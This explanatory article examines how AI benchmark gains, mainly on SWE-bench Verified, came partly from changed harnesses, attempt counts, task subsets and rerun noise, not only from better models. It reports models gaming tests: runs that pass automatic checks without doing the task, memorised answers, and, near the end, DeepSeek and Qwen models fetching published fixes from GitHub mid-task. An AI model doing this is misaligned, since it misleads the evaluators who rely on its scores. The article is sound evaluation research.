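# Benchmark jumps that came partly from changed test conditions rather than better AI models

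## What a benchmark score measures besides the model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish the percentage it solves. That percentage depends on the whole set-up, though most readers take it as a measure of the model alone. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on the puzzle games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of software around it and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

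Such differences matter when people compare two models, especially when they read a rising score as a sign that AI is nearing some dangerous ability. The rise may come from a better model, from changed **test conditions**, or both. Test conditions are everything that affects the score apart from the model: the surrounding software, the amount of text and the number of tries that the tester allows, any feedback along the way, the choice of tasks and the rule for marking them. The **headline score**, the single figure that a developer or the press highlights, reflects both the model and the test conditions.

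### From task to score

Older language-model benchmarks graded one reply to each question. An agentic test gives the model a job with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or breaking into a practice network. A language model only reads and writes text, so another program, called the **harness** (or scaffold in many sources), has to carry out its actions. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and method for handling long histories.

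A run begins when the harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model might reply with a command to open a file. The harness extracts the command, executes it, adds the result to the history and sends the history back. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the harness stops the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts each of these steps as a decision of the harness, including what the model gets to see. At each step, the model has only the text that the harness sends, so it has no record of earlier steps unless the harness includes one.

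Testers cap the length of a run because longer runs cost more money. The **token budget** is the most text a model may read and write on one task before the tester stops the run, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Where the budget includes what the model reads, a long history uses up the budget quickly, because the model rereads it at every step. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history outgrows that limit, a harness can drop the oldest part or use **compaction**, which replaces the older part with a summary so that the model can continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likens a test with one tight budget to examining a human expert who has far too little time. A failure on such a test may mean only that the budget ran out.

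An **attempt** is one independent try at a task, from a clean start to the end of the run. Within one attempt, a tester may let the model hand in several answers, or **submissions**, and think again between them. The result then depends heavily on the feedback the model gets after each one. McFadyen and colleagues ran one version of their test in which the model was told only that its submission had been received, and another in which it was told whether the answer was correct. In the second version the model knows when to keep searching, but few people with an unsolved problem could give it that feedback.

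The list of tasks is also a test condition. A **variant** is a separately published version of a benchmark with its own task list. For example, SWE-bench, which consists of real faults from public software projects, has variants including Lite, Verified and Pro. A score on one variant is a poor guide to the score on another. A **subset** is the part of a benchmark's tasks that the tester ran or counted. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 tasks. If the tester leaves out ten that the model failed, perhaps because they would not run properly on the available machines, the score rises from 60% to 67% (60 out of 90), even though the model solved the same tasks.

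A benchmark score also depends on **elicitation**, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, does this. Staff first try a new model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a token and time limit. Afterwards they check whether the limits were high enough and look for runs in which the model satisfied the automatic check without doing the task. Human reviewers settle those cases and can change the score. More elicitation is often justified, since a poor harness can hide an ability that the model has. But if testers put more effort into the new model than they put into the old one, they have changed the test conditions between the two.

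### Several attempts at one task

Allowing more attempts is the simplest way to raise a score, and the arithmetic is easy for a single task. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, allowing 10 attempts and counting any success raises its expected score on that task from 20% to about 89% (1 − 0.8^10), with no change to the model.

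For a whole benchmark, **pass@k** is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Putting the average score into the formula for a single task does not give this share correctly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print three problems from their programming benchmark HumanEval on which their model Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36, for which the formula gives a 99% chance of success in ten attempts. Calculated separately for each task, the chances are almost 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%.

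The error is treating attempts as independent across the benchmark. Attempts at the same task may well be independent, but when tasks differ in difficulty, a failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard for this model and that the next attempt will fail too. METR reports that on tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks, but the real ceiling was around two thirds.

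*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average over a benchmark can improve much more slowly, as a power of k, when a small fraction of tasks have extremely low success probabilities, because those tasks come to make up most of the remaining failures. Across HumanEval, Chen and colleagues measured 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If each attempt had a 28.8% chance of success on every task, the expected score would have reached 97% after ten. Measuring what extra attempts contributed to a score therefore requires running them, because a published single-attempt score and a value of k are not enough to calculate it.

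To keep the estimate steady, Chen and colleagues drew n samples per task, more than the k they needed. If c of the n samples were correct, they computed the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain at least one correct answer, then averaged that share over the tasks. This avoids the bias that comes from estimating p first and putting the estimate into the formula.

Pass@k also requires someone to recognise the correct attempt. In programming, automatic tests can do this, if the user has them. Chen and colleagues took 100 samples per problem from a version of Codex with extra training. They solved 77.5% of the problems by choosing the sample that passed the tests, but 44.5% by choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. With one sample per problem, they solved 37.7%.

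**Majority voting** needs no outside check. The tester draws many answers and scores only the most common one, a method sources write as cons@k or maj@k. It suits questions with a short, definite answer, such as a number, where it is clear whether two replies agree. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proved that as the number of samples grows, accuracy settles at the share of tasks on which the right answer is the model's single most likely answer. In the earlier task with p = 0.2, the right answer wins the vote if the other 80% of replies are spread over dozens of different mistakes, but it loses if 30% of replies make the same mistake. Drawing more samples then makes the wrong result more certain. Under pass@k, the model would eventually get credit in both cases.

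The gap can be very wide. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems, sampling up to 10,000 answers to each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers chose one answer per problem, by voting or with a second model that graded the answers, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority-vote score is therefore closer than a pass@k score to what a user could obtain, but it still reflects many samples and is not comparable to another model's single-answer score.

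### Time horizons and capability thresholds

Percentages on a benchmark stop being informative once models solve nearly everything. One alternative is a model's **time horizon**, the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people on a collection of mostly software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results, relating its chance of success to the time people need, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are human working time, and the model often finishes much sooner.

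The **doubling time** is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at the slower rate and 30 at the faster.

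Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

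These trends attract attention because of **capability thresholds**, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards apply. Such an ability might be carrying out a serious cyber attack or greatly speeding up AI research. Safeguards take time to build, so it helps to know roughly when a model will reach a threshold. The usual method is to find a benchmark that seems related to the ability, plot the scores of successive models and extend the curve. Kwa and colleagues used a similar method to calculate that AI systems could automate many month-long software tasks within five years, provided that the results carried over to real work.

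Benchmarks can also inform judgements that a model has already crossed a threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had probably passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She was responding to her colleagues' study of the company's internal data, which relied partly on an index of benchmark results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement.

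A trend of this kind can mislead because the benchmark may be a poor proxy for the dangerous ability, or because the points on the curve may come from different test conditions. If testers gave later models larger budgets or better harnesses, the slope partly reflects those changes. Conversely, a budget that was ample for an old model may stop a new one before it finishes, which flattens the curve even though the models are still improving.

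### Splitting a rise into two parts

Write S(M, C) for the score of model M under conditions C. An old model M1 has a published score under old conditions C1, and a new model M2 has one under new conditions C2. The headline change is S(M2, C2) − S(M1, C1), and it splits into

- the model part, S(M2, C1) − S(M1, C1), and
- the conditions part, S(M2, C2) − S(M2, C1).

The model part is a **like-for-like comparison**, meaning that both models are tested under the same conditions. It measures how far the score would have risen if nobody had changed the test. The two parts always add up to the headline change, because the new model's score under the old conditions is added in one part and subtracted in the other.

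| | Old conditions (C1) | New conditions (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (M1) | 20% | 30% |
| New model (M2) | 35% | 70% |

The headline change is 50 points. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 15 points and the conditions for 35. If the conditions are changed first, they account for 10 points and the model for 40. Both splits are correct, and they differ by 25 points because the new model gains more from the new conditions than the old one does, which statisticians call an interaction. Zhang and colleagues expect interactions to be common with harnesses. For example, a harness that makes a model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Anyone who reports only one split should say which order it follows, and it is better to report both when all four scores are available.

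Often, some of the four scores are missing. A developer may publish only the new model's score under the new conditions and compare it with the old model's score from an earlier table. If a third model has scores under both sets of conditions, its gain gives a rough estimate of how much the changed conditions contributed, assuming the new model would have gained about as much. Without those scores, readers can't tell how much of the total gain came from the conditions and how much from the model. If the tester changed both the harness and the budget, the contribution from the conditions can't be divided between them.

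Scores also vary by chance. A **rerun** of the same model under unchanged conditions shows by how much. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation is 5 points for the score of one run and about 7 points for the difference between two runs. A small score change attributed to the model or to the conditions may therefore be due to chance alone.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that testers either use one harness for all models or run every model with several harnesses. Using one harness gives a clean comparison, but only for that harness. Using several gives a score for each pairing of model and harness and shows how the two interact, but it requires more runs. They also argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. The claim therefore doesn't establish how much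 of a jump between two distant generations came from the harness, because those models may differ greatly in ability.

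## SWE-bench: how the set of counted tasks changed from one report to the next

SWE-bench measures how often a language model can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers keep code and discuss its faults. A user who finds a fault describes it in a post called an issue. A developer then submits a repair, called a pull request, and often adds tests to check it. In each task, the model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that resolves the issue.

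The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after applying each fix and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, including 850 from the web framework Django but only 11 from Flask, a smaller one.

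SWE-bench grades the model's change with the same tests, which the model never sees. To get credit for a task, the change has to pass every test that the human repair fixed. It also has to pass every test that worked both before and after the repair (a median of 51 per task), because a failure there would mean the change had damaged another part of the program.

The average issue is 195 words long, but the average codebase has 438,000 lines, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore chose some files for each model and had it write the repair in a single reply. Claude 2, the best model in their original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program picked the files and 4.80% when it received exactly the files the human developer had edited. With the developer's files, it resolved 15.9% of the tasks from Requests, a library for fetching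 web pages, but only 1.9% of those from the algebra system SymPy. A score on part of the benchmark can therefore depend heavily on which tasks that part includes.

### Lite and Verified

Running all 2,294 tasks is slow and expensive, and developers learn little from a score of 2%. Jimenez and colleagues therefore published SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained and to concentrate on bug fixes. They ran six models on both sets in the same way, and all six scored higher on Lite. Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 4.33%, Claude 2 from 1.97% to 3.00% and GPT-4 Turbo from 1.31% to 2.67%. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled with no change to the model, but 2.67% of 300 is only eight tasks, so chance may account for part of the difference.

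OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that by August 2024 the best entries on the public leaderboard had reached 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite, though the two scores may have come from different systems. Anyone who compared a new Lite score with an older score on the full benchmark could have mistaken the effect of easier tasks for a large improvement in AI.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, but found that some tasks were close to impossible. In one task, a user reports that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". A model could fix this bug sensibly and still fail, because the hidden test passes only if the program warns that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't access. OpenAI also found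 issue descriptions too vague to show what the developers wanted, and test environments that caused failures whatever code the model wrote.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen ones. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct repair. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI acknowledged that such a strict rule also removes some good tasks. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks for the new variant, SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the long tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random.

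OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, using the Agentless harness both times. Since the model and harness stayed the same, the whole 17-point rise came from the change in tasks.

Its size depends on how many tasks OpenAI removed and how rarely GPT-4o solved them. Let s be the score on the tasks that remain, r the score on the removed tasks and f the fraction removed. The score on the whole list is (1 − f)s + fr, so removing the tasks raises the score by

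f(s − r).

With f = 0.683, s = 0.332 and a rise of 0.172, r comes to about 8%, so GPT-4o solved about one in three of the tasks that passed the screening and one in twelve of those that failed it. The value of r is approximate because OpenAI did not screen every task and favoured long ones when it chose the final 500. If every removed task had been impossible, GPT-4o would have scored about 50% on the rest.

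Part of the rise may have come from an easier mix of tasks. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% of the tasks in the full benchmark in less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of those in Verified. OpenAI therefore compared success rates within each level of difficulty, averaged over several harnesses. A shift toward short tasks alone would not have changed these rates, and they appear to have stayed the same between the full benchmark and Lite. They were higher on Verified, most clearly in the two easiest levels, which contain most of the tasks. This supports OpenAI's explanation that the screening removed broken tasks at every level.

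Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted Verified because some of the original tasks are impossible without information from outside the issue. However, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the screened set over-represents clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, unlike what most engineers face in their daily work. The 33.2% is the better measure of whether GPT-4o could repair a well-described fault, but a poorer guide to how often the model would have resolved an issue straight from GitHub.

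### Scores from a random quarter of the tasks

Developers have also published scores on only some of a variant's tasks. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, an AI agent for software development. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* claimed a score of 13.86% on a random quarter of the benchmark, against a previous best of 1.96%. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) states that Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks. Cognition used a subset to shorten the test, and noted that Jimenez and colleagues had done the same.

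Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks (574) to save money. To see whether this quarter was typical, they also calculated the other models' scores on it. When the models were given the right files, Claude 2 dropped from 4.80% on the full benchmark to 4.01% on the quarter, while SWE-Llama 13b, which they had trained for this kind of work, rose from 3.97% to 4.54% and overtook it. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the quarter was not noticeably easier or harder than the full benchmark. That is fair for the average, but the quarter was too small to rank two models less than a percentage point apart.

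Devin's lead was far larger than that. For a random sample of 570 of the 2,294 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Devin would probably have scored between 11% and 16% on the full benchmark, so the choice of tasks can't explain the rise from 1.96%.

The rest of the set-up might explain much of the gain. Claude 2 had scored 1.96% with a single reply and files picked by a search program. Devin could move around the code, run programs and correct its mistakes for up to 45 minutes. Cognition acknowledged that the settings were not strictly comparable and used the higher baseline of 4.80% in its chart. It did not identify the language models inside Devin in its report, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness.

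Cognition also gave Devin the hidden tests for 100 sampled tasks, and the success rate rose to 23%. One newly solved task requires an error message with exact wording, which Cognition considered impossible to guess without the test. OpenAI set out to remove this kind of fault five months later.

OpenAI then published a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o on Verified, more than twice Devin's. GPT-4o with Agentless had scored 16% on the original benchmark, so about 17 of the 19 points between the two headline scores came from the change of variant. The other 2 or so came from the difference between the two systems, each a model with its harness, and are within the margin of error on Devin's score.

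### Tasks left out because they would not run

With Verified, developers began to leave out tasks whose software environment they couldn't reproduce on their machines. Each task needs an old version of a program and old versions of everything that program depends on. Without them, the tests may fail even on the human repair, in which case a correct repair by the model would fail too.

In February 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* gives the headline score as 70.3%. According to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*, that score covered the 489 of 500 tasks that were compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure. OpenAI used a fixed set of 477 tasks for all its runs, which it had validated on its own machines, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5*.

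Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the institute's own evaluations, which use 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI dropped the other 16 because they did not run reliably. Typically, their tests needed internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, or the required software versions were incompatible. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since repaired many such faults for their official leaderboard. Anthropic fixed the problems it had and used all 500 tasks for later models.

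By the formula for removed tasks, the score on all 500 tasks is lowest if the model would have failed every omitted task and highest if it would have solved them all. These limits differ by the fraction omitted, f, which is 2.2 percentage points for Anthropic's 11 tasks, 3.2 for Epoch AI's 16 and 4.6 for OpenAI's 23.

| Model | Tasks counted | Published score | Score on 500 if it failed all omitted tasks | Score on 500 if it solved all omitted tasks |
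|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The change in Anthropic's task list could have hidden a little progress. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed all 11 omitted tasks, its score on the full list would have been 1.5 points lower than the published one. A later Claude model tested on the full list would then have had to improve by 1.5 points just to match the published score.

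### GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 500

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 with a score of 74.5%. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and called it the state of the art. That claim was based on a lead of 0.4 points over a model that had attempted 23 more tasks. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement listed the 23 tasks it had left out. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had already noted that Anthropic's scores covered all 500 tasks and OpenAI's only 477.

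GPT-5 solved about 357 of 477 tasks, or 74.9%. If the 23 omitted tasks count as failures, its score falls to 71.4% (357 of 500), about 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 to overtake Claude on the full list.

Removing the same 23 tasks from Claude's score would also have made the task lists the same. Claude solved about 372 of the 500 tasks. If 15 or fewer of these were among the 23, it solved more of the remaining 477 than GPT-5 did; otherwise, GPT-5 was ahead. Neither announcement gives results for the omitted tasks, so readers can't tell from the published scores which model would have led on either list. The published gap equals two tasks in 500, which a rerun could easily reverse. The two companies also used their own prompts and tools, so the test conditions would have differed even with identical lists.

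Other rankings from the same weeks are more reliable. Maginative's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3* compared Claude's 74.5% with the 69.1% of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, although the two models were scored on different numbers of tasks. The difference doesn't affect their order, because o3 would have reached only 70.5% even if it had solved all 23 omitted tasks.

GPT-5 outscored o3 by 5.8 points, or about 28 tasks, on the same set of 477 tasks. But OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt did not help o3. OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's score without the prompt, so some of the 5.8 points may come from the prompt rather than a better model.

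### Were the omitted tasks easier or harder than average?

OpenAI said it left out the 23 tasks because their human-written solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. If so, it chose them regardless of whether its models could solve them, and counting them as failures would penalise GPT-5 for a fault in that infrastructure. The 71.5%, which counts all 23 as failures, is a lower limit, and a realistic estimate has to allow for some successes among them.

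OpenAI's list of 23 omitted tasks has an unusual mix of projects. Seven tasks come from the plotting library Matplotlib, which supplied 8% of the full benchmark. Only two come from Django, which supplied 37%, and none come from SymPy. Some projects are harder than others, so this mix could have made the omitted tasks harder or easier as a group. Claude 2's success rates by project, weighted by the mix of the 23 tasks, average about 4.5%, compared with 4.8% on the full benchmark. This suggests that the omitted tasks come from projects of about average difficulty. The evidence is weak because it doesn't account for differences between individual tasks and relies on a model from 2023.

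Epoch AI offers more direct evidence from the 16 tasks it omitted, which may not be the same as OpenAI's. It used results from the official leaderboard, where the maintainers of SWE-bench run every model with the same simple harness. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scored 59.9% there on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. It therefore solved about ten of the 16, or 63%, which is close to its average on the other tasks.

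The omitted tasks may be a little harder than average for a stronger model. Epoch AI found that 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one run on an earlier version of that leaderboard. No model solved the other five in those runs, so none of those models could have scored above 69% on the 16 tasks.

If GPT-5 solved the 23 tasks OpenAI omitted at GPT-5 Mini's success rate of 63%, it would score 74.3% on the full list. At a rate of 69% it would score 74.6%, and at its own average of 74.9% its score would not change. The omission therefore probably added less than a point to GPT-5's score. However, all three estimates are within half a point of Claude's 74.5%, one below it and two above. The data support a tie between the two models rather than OpenAI's claim to a new state of the art.

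### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details missing from the issue, such as a function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features not requested in the issue. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks from the issue alone, an honest score could not go much above 84%.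 But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each reproduced the human repair or exact details of the issue for some tasks, a sign that it had seen them in training. Using the same test conditions for two models does not correct for this, because one may have seen more of the answers. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting Verified scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that variant's tasks are broken too.

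## SWE-bench: what harnesses and extra attempts added

In the first SWE-bench tests, a model wrote its repair in a single reply and never ran the code. Developers soon built harnesses that let the model explore the project and test its changes, and scores rose steeply even for models that stayed the same. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4 solved 8 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (2.7%) with an early harness that retrieved files for it, and 85 (28.3%) with a later one called CodeR. If both runs used the same model, the whole rise came from the test conditions. However, OpenAI names the model only as GPT-4, which covers several releases, so a small part of the rise may have come from differences between releases.

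More than half of that rise came with SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model commands for searching the project, editing files and running programs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the first experimental evidence that a redesigned interface can raise SWE-bench scores for a fixed model. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the harness, reports six runs of GPT-4 on Lite that averaged 17.9%. The best and worst runs differed by only four tasks, so luck can't explain the jump from 2.7%.

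Giving Claude 2 the right files had added less than three points to its score, so finding the right files explains little of the gain. An agent harness also lets the model check its work. Anthropic described a 12-step attempt in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script to reproduce the fault, changed the source code and ran the script again to check the fix. Some attempts took more than 100 steps, and others ended only when the history became too long for the model to read.

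The six SWE-agent runs also show how much extra attempts could have added. GPT-4 solved 23.9% of the tasks in at least one of two attempts and 32.7% in at least one of six. The six-attempt score is higher than CodeR's 28.3%, although a single SWE-agent attempt scored ten points lower than CodeR.

OpenAI saw GPT-4's range from 2.7% to 28.3% as a reason to test models for dangerous abilities repeatedly, including after training, because outside developers can make a released model more capable by building a better harness. The gain was real for anyone who used GPT-4 in the better harness, but it isn't evidence that the models themselves were improving quickly.

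### One attempt or many

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's headline score of 70.3% came from several attempts at each task. With a single attempt, the model scored 63.7% on the same 489 tasks, according to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* led with single-attempt scores for the next generation and explained the higher scores in an appendix. *Claude Sonnet 5*, by Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, gives a similar pair of Anthropic scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

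| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, one selected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points |

Anthropic got the higher scores for the Claude 4 models by having each model attempt every task several times in parallel. It then discarded every change that broke the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A separate scoring model chose the best of the remaining changes, and the hidden tests graded only that one.

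The result is stricter than pass@k, because a correct repair doesn't count if the scoring model doesn't select it. The selection doesn't rely on the hidden tests, so a user could in principle get the same result with a comparable scoring model (Anthropic's was internal) and the money for the extra attempts. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it used, so readers can't work out what the extra seven points cost.

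In *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, Augment Code describes trying majority voting and other simple ways of combining attempts. It decided not to pursue them because it considered them too expensive for everyday use.

Comparing scores from different numbers of attempts would distort the gain between model generations. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 9.0 points with one attempt (63.7% to 72.7%) and by 9.9 points with several (70.3% to 80.2%). Comparing the older model's score with several attempts to the newer model's score with one would show a rise of only 2.4 points, while the reverse would show a rise of 16.5 points.

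Even the like-for-like figures come from slightly different test conditions. Anthropic moved from 489 tasks to 500 and removed a planning tool that it had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer models scored higher with fewer tools, so the harness probably doesn't explain the nine-point gain.

Anthropic's single-attempt scores for Claude 4, 72.5% and 72.7%, are probably averages over several runs, because one run on 500 tasks can produce only multiples of 0.2%.

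### How far a score moves on a rerun

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between reruns. They combined three open models with two harnesses, used two settings for each combination, and ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 23.9%, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

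Bjarnason and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, runs differ because the chips process many requests together and round their calculations slightly differently each time. One different token early in a run can change what the model does next, and the team found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

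Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation and sometimes lowered the score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming, averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of 0 in the researchers' own simple harness, nano-agent. That 11-point drop is larger than the single-attempt gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.

Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Their standard deviations support a slightly wider margin. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has one of

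1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points.

About one time in 20, two runs of an unchanged set-up would then differ by more than 4 points. If each set-up was run only once, a claimed gain smaller than that can't be told apart from noise. With ten runs of each, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. The gains of 6.6 to 7.5 points from Anthropic's selection step are too large for this kind of noise to explain.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. When DeepSWE-preview attempted each task five times in R2E-Gym, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so success depended on the run for more than a third of the benchmark. *WatchPoint* (2026) found similar instability in web development, where 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the researchers repeated the first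 attempt at a temperature of 0.

### Seven models in three harnesses

A comparison of two harnesses needs the same control, because scores can differ even between two runs of one harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most earlier comparisons lacked it. They note that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI advertised its own harness as scoring 2.4 points higher than Claude Code, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation.

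Liu and Han tested Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can only type commands into a terminal, and an attempt stops if its history outgrows the model's limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product, and OpenCode, an open-source one, add special tools for reading and editing files and use compaction. They also send longer instructions with every step, about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

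Liu and Han dropped eight tasks that need a public web service for grading and divided the other 492 into two groups. The first group has the 45 tasks that human reviewers expected to take more than an hour, where a good harness ought to matter most. All seven models attempted these in every harness. Four of the models also attempted the remaining 447 tasks, of which about 445 could produce a valid score. They reran every model under the same conditions in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three.

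At first, the models could use the web. In 312 of 439 attempts (71%), DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. In 152 cases, the model cited the number of the issue or pull request it was working on. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

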